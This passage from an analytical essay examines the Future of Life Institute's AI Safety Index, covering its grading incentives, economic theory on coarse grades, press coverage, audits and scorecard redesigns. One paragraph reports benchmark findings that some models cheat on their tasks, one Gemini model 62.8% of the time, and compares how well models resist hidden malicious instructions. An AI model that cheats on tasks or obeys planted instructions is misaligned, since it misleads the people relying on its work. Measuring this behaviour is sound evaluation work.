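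A C+ from a panel that calls the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate" isn't praise, so it can make Anthropic look acceptable only if readers remember that it ranked first and forget the grade and the criticism. Neither side has measured whether they do.

### Grading and campaigning at once

The Future of Life Institute shows that an organisation can grade companies and oppose what they are building. It has campaigned for a pause since 2023 and for a ban on superintelligence since October 2025. The institute's home page lists the index next to Protect What's Human, its multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Its newsletter issue *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) announced that year's grades and carried an appeal to lawmakers that called a verifiable pause "technically feasible and politically popular".

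It even counts support for the campaign toward the grades. One of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company has endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, going from nothing to full marks on this one would add 0.07 to a company's overall score. That is a small reward for supporting a ban on what several of these companies say they want to build, but it is more than Anthropic needs for a B-.

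The combination makes it hard for anyone who knows the institute's other work to mistake it for a supporter of the leading company. But a company with an F could dismiss its grade as part of the campaign. Greenpeace was in the same position with electronics makers, and companies still responded to its ranking. However, Greenpeace could answer its critics with a laboratory test, which the institute usually can't.

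### What each company has to gain or lose

How much pressure the grades put on a company depends on which result the company cares about. The next table uses the Summer 2026 scores, on the assumption that the other companies' scores stay the same and the institute keeps rounding down.

| Company | Score | Can lose and keep its place | Needs to move up a place | Needs for the next letter grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
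| Anthropic | 2.66 | 0.37 | – | 0.04 (B-) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.02 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.29 (C+) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.38 (C-) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.12 (D) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.13 (D) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.05 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 (D-) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 0.15 | 0.37 (D-) |

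If Anthropic cares only about being first, it has no reason to improve and a lot of room to get worse. Even if it gave up on existential safety and its D+ there became a zero, its overall score would fall by at most 0.28, and it would keep both first place and its C+.

Anthropic needs 0.04 more for a B-, and raising its score in any one domain by a single step would add at least 0.05. Going from a B+ to an A- in information sharing, for example, would add 0.07. But the company could also get a B- by luck, without doing anything, because one of three reviewers marking one domain a full letter higher would add 0.06. That makes the incentive to improve weak.

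The Future of Life Institute's website lists recommendations for each company as ways to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". The first one for Anthropic is to reverse the withdrawal of its pause pledge, which isn't a modest effort for a company that thinks pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. By the rough estimate in the section on the pledges, restoring the pledge might be worth 0.13. That would earn the B-, but so would the single step in information sharing, and a company that only wanted the higher grade would choose the easier step.

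To earn an A, Anthropic would need another 1.34 points, and it couldn't get them by improving only where improvement is easy. Even with an A+ in every domain except existential safety, it would need about 2.5 there, between a C+ and a B-. But a company could earn a B with a zero in existential safety, since an A- in the other five domains would give it an average of 3.08.

Mistral, at the bottom of the ranking, can gain a higher place sooner than a better letter grade, whereas Anthropic can gain only a better letter. Mistral trails DeepSeek by 0.14, so it needs another 0.15 to get out of last place but 0.37 to get out of the Fs. Its score implies that its five Fs average a little over 0.2. A safety framework as good as Meta's, which got a C-, would therefore add about 0.25 and take Mistral to roughly 0.58, which is above DeepSeek but still an F. The same improvement would take DeepSeek to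 about 0.7, on the border of a D-.

So far there is little evidence that Anthropic is trying to earn the next letter grade. Its score was 0.03 short of a B- in December 2025 and 0.04 short in July 2026. But gains in other domains made up for its lower score in risk assessment, so it may have tried and missed.

### What economists have proved about letter grades

Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos studied a similar problem in *Grading Exams: 100, 99, 98, … or A, B, C?* (2010). In their model, students choose how hard to work, their scores depend partly on luck, and each student cares about how many classmates rank above and below them. The teacher wants them to work as hard as possible and decides in advance how to turn scores into grades. Dubey and Geanakoplos prove that when students differ a lot in ability, the best fixed scale always groups scores into broad grades rather than reporting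 exact marks.

An invented example shows why. A strong student scores 80 to 90 if she works and 70 to 80 if she doesn't. A weak student scores 50 to 60 if he works and 40 to 50 if he doesn't. With exact marks she always comes first, so neither has a reason to work. Now suppose the teacher gives an A from 85, a B from 50 and a C below that. If she works, she has an even chance of an A, and if she doesn't, she gets a B and may tie with him. If he works, he gets a B and ties with her whenever she misses the A. If he doesn't, he gets a C and ranks below her. Both now have a reason to work, and it helps that the A is hard to get even for her. Dubey and Geanakoplos find that the best scale gives out fewer As than there are strong students.

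The Future of Life Institute publishes scores to two decimals, so it is closer to the teacher who publishes exact marks. If it published only whole letters, rounded down, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all have a C, Meta a D and the other five an F. Anthropic would no longer be first, and would need another 0.34 for a B to stand out. Google DeepMind would drop to a D if it lost 0.02. The bottom five would have less reason to improve, because Mistral would have to triple its score before its grade changed.

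Dubey and Geanakoplos also prove that a fixed scale motivates students better than grading on a curve, as long as one student's luck doesn't affect another's. That supports the institute's choice of absolute standards. Their other assumptions fit AI companies less well. Companies care about sales as well as status, and they can raise their scores by improving their documents instead of making their models safer. The panel may also change its standards as AI models become more dangerous, whereas the teacher in the paper fixes the scale before the exam.

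Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen reached a similar recommendation for a different reason in *Coarse Grades* (2018). They studied certifiers, such as bodies that approve products, that try to tell the public as much as possible. Companies know their own quality and choose whether to pay to apply. They prove that the best set of broad grades leaves the public better informed than exact marks, because broad grades persuade middling companies to apply.

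Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applying for certification costs a company as much as 30 points of reputation are worth. If the certifier publishes exact marks, only companies at 60 or above apply. The public assumes that silent companies average 30, so a company at 60 gains just enough to cover the cost, and any company below 60 gains less. If the certifier instead gives one shared grade to all companies between 30 and 60, the public treats each of them as a 45 and assumes that silent companies average 15. A company at 30 then gains 30 points, which is enough for it to apply. The public still can't tell a 35 from a 55, but it now knows that both are between 30 and 60, when before it knew only that they were below 60.

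No company can opt out of the AI Safety Index, so this result applies only to the parts that need a company's cooperation. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey in 2026, and most of the companies contacted for the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025 declined to write a report. Broader grades might persuade some of them to take part. But in the example, a company that scores 30 applies because the public will assume it scored 45. Attracting companies this way makes the weaker ones look better than they are, which is the concern behind the legitimation claim.

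### What the headlines led with

If a ranking mainly endorses the winner, news stories about it should lead with the winner. Five separate pieces on the July 2026 edition show how they began:

- Axios put the weakened safety pledges in its headline and its first sentence.
- Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), from the national programme Here & Now, also led with the pledges.
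- AFP's story, which several outlets ran, appeared in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* with the low marks in the headline, but its first sentence began with Anthropic's top score.
- eWeek put the low marks in its headline and its first sentence.
- Krishan led with the winner in both, in order to ask how the "safest" company could have a reported link to a missile strike on a girls' school.

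Two headlines therefore led with the pledges, two with low marks and one, which was hostile, with the winner. None encouraged readers to trust Anthropic. This is weak evidence against the legitimation claim. The sample is five English-language pieces about one edition, including a personal newsletter. It leaves out settings where a ranking might do more to reassure people, such as a sales presentation or a job interview, and does not show what readers remembered a month later.

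The institute's own summaries mentioned the winners earlier than most of the press did. Its list of key findings opens with the leaders, and its newsletter put the retreat from earlier commitments sixth of nine. The headline of its previous edition put the finding that practices fell short first, followed by the top performers widening the gap. Axios, by contrast, reported the broken promises before the ranking.

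### Who can act on a grade

Businesses that buy AI models can change supplier more easily than anyone else on this list. But they mostly need to know how a particular model behaves, and a company-wide grade is little help with that. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is closer to what they need. According to iAfrica, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the least likely to cheat on its tasks, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted hidden malicious instructions best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated 62.8% of the time. A buyer who relied on Google DeepMind's C grade would not know which of its models to avoid.

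Staff have influence out of proportion to their numbers because companies compete hard for a small group of researchers. They have also acted together in public. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Future of Life Institute reported the letter in the same newsletter as the grades. The letter supports part of the pressure claim, since it shows that people inside the companies want more caution than their employers practise. But the signatories asked a government to act on the whole industry. If the ranking had shaped how they saw the problem, one would expect them to have asked the lower-ranked companies to catch up with Anthropic instead.

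Job applicants can make better use of a ranking because they actually choose between companies. Supporters of both claims would expect applicants to favour the top-ranked company, but they disagree about whether that is good. A graduate who picks Anthropic because it came first puts pressure on OpenAI to improve, but also helps Anthropic build more powerful models while feeling reassured by an outside grade.

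Investors gained a way to act only recently, when Anthropic filed for a share offering in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reported that the shares were due to go on sale in November. A grade could affect the share price, since the filing makes safety part of the investment. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the 335-page filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS that this was a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk.

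Unhappy shareholders would still have little power over Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, and that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. With that much money, it doesn't need to please the next investor. Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, its lawyers and bankers expected investors to see such sacrifices as a drawback, so a better safety grade might not raise the share price.

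The filing would also be a natural place for Anthropic to use its rank to impress investors. Anthropic certainly wants the reputation that a first place would support. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the document suggests that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with AI risk. But that is the company's own assessment, and the press accounts don't establish whether it also relies on outside grades. Nokia's notice about its place in Greenpeace's ranking and Volkswagen's annual report are direct evidence of companies using rankings to impress investors. For Anthropic, that part of the legitimation claim remains a prediction.

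Unlike the others, legislators can make a practice compulsory for every company at once. A scorecard gives them a list of practices that at least one company already follows, so a company can't easily call a rule impossible. It also shows them how many companies don't follow each practice. The institute asks regulators where clearer indicators would be most useful, and it grades companies on how they behave towards lawmakers. Reviewers marked OpenAI down for opposing California's SB 53 and for reversing its position on a law in Illinois within a month.

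A ranking could also lead legislators to treat the top company as a neutral adviser. *AI #197*, by Mowshowitz, reported that Amodei's second essay on pacing set out five things that AI legislation needs. His suggestions may be good, but his company's C+ is not evidence that they are.

### What compulsory audits would change

The panel puts more hope in auditors than in voluntary commitments. In its conclusion, the institute names Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, as one of the new laws that offer "real levers for accountability". The panel warns that these laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously and don't let audits become a box-ticking exercise.

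Other arrangements require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't itself require them to hire any. In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that promises an outside auditor. The president himself described the accord as self-policing, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, although Mowshowitz described OpenAI's version as only "some form" of the idea.

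Auditors are useful to voluntary graders mainly because they can read internal records and interview staff, which lets them check whether a company's official reports are true and whether it keeps its promises. Graders can replace some of their guesses with facts if auditors publish what they find. If auditors report only to the company or a regulator, graders will learn little more than that an audit took place.

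Audits won't make graders redundant. An auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework can establish that it kept its promises, even if the promises were weak. Anthropic could pass such an audit on its 2026 policy without having a pause pledge. Someone still has to judge whether the policy is good enough and compare it with other companies' policies.

Audits could also make the legitimation problem worse. Readers can see from a C+ that something is missing, whereas "passed an independent audit" sounds as if the company has no safety problems. Much depends on who pays the auditor. The institute's reviewers already doubted the independence of some outside tests because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had paid the testers.

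Once the law requires an audit, having one also stops being a reason for a high mark. Graders then have to judge the quality of the audit, or they will give every company the Illinois law covers the same credit for obeying it. Companies the law doesn't cover would become easier to tell apart, since any that paid for an audit would have done so voluntarily.

### Changing the scorecard

Graders can also alter how much a ranking reassures people without collecting new evidence. Three changes would do this, and each has a drawback.

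A grader could cap the overall grade at the grade of the weakest domain. The argument for this is that good documents don't make up for having no plan to keep control of the system. But a full cap would fail six of the nine companies and leave them no reward for improving in other domains. A looser cap, which let the overall grade be at most two steps above the weakest domain, could keep some of that reward. Under it, Anthropic and OpenAI would each get a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D.

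With the looser cap, Anthropic would share first place, and the only way back to a C+ would be to raise its grade for existential safety from a D+ to a C-. The company's easiest improvement would then be in the domain that the panel thinks matters most. The objection is that so much would depend on a domain with four indicators, where the evidence is about systems that don't exist yet. A company might also write a strategy document just to raise its grade, and reviewers would have to judge whether it was any good.

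A grader could avoid publishing a ranking by listing the companies alphabetically, giving broad letter grades without decimals, or publishing each domain separately, so that no company could call itself first overall. Gray Swan's results show how this might look, because the best company depends on the hazard. But readers can sort a list themselves, and journalists would probably do it for them. Anthropic would also still be first or tied for first in each of the institute's domains, going by the printed letter grades.

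Losing the ranking would also take pressure off the companies at the bottom. Greenpeace thought that competition had pushed several low-ranked electronics makers to improve. Mistral, which needs only 0.15 to escape last place, might respond to a ranking when it wouldn't respond to an F. As a compromise, the institute could publish exact scores for companies that fall short of a modest standard, such as a C, and only letter grades for the rest. Weak companies could then see every small gain, and the leaders would have to earn a B to separate themselves. The institute would need to explain why it was withholding the other scores, and Anthropic could fairly ask why its lead had disappeared.

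The easiest change is to say that first place is no endorsement. The institute already writes that "even the strongest performers remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations". Journalists can quote this sentence, and the institute can point to it if a company advertises its rank. But a company can quote its rank without the warning. Nokia publicised its place although Greenpeace had been saying from the start that no electronics maker was green. A warning works better when it is hard to separate from the result. The institute could print the pass mark beside every grade, so that anyone who copied Anthropic's C+ would also copy the pass mark. It could also put the withdrawn pledges ahead of the ranking in its list of findings, as Axios did in its headline.
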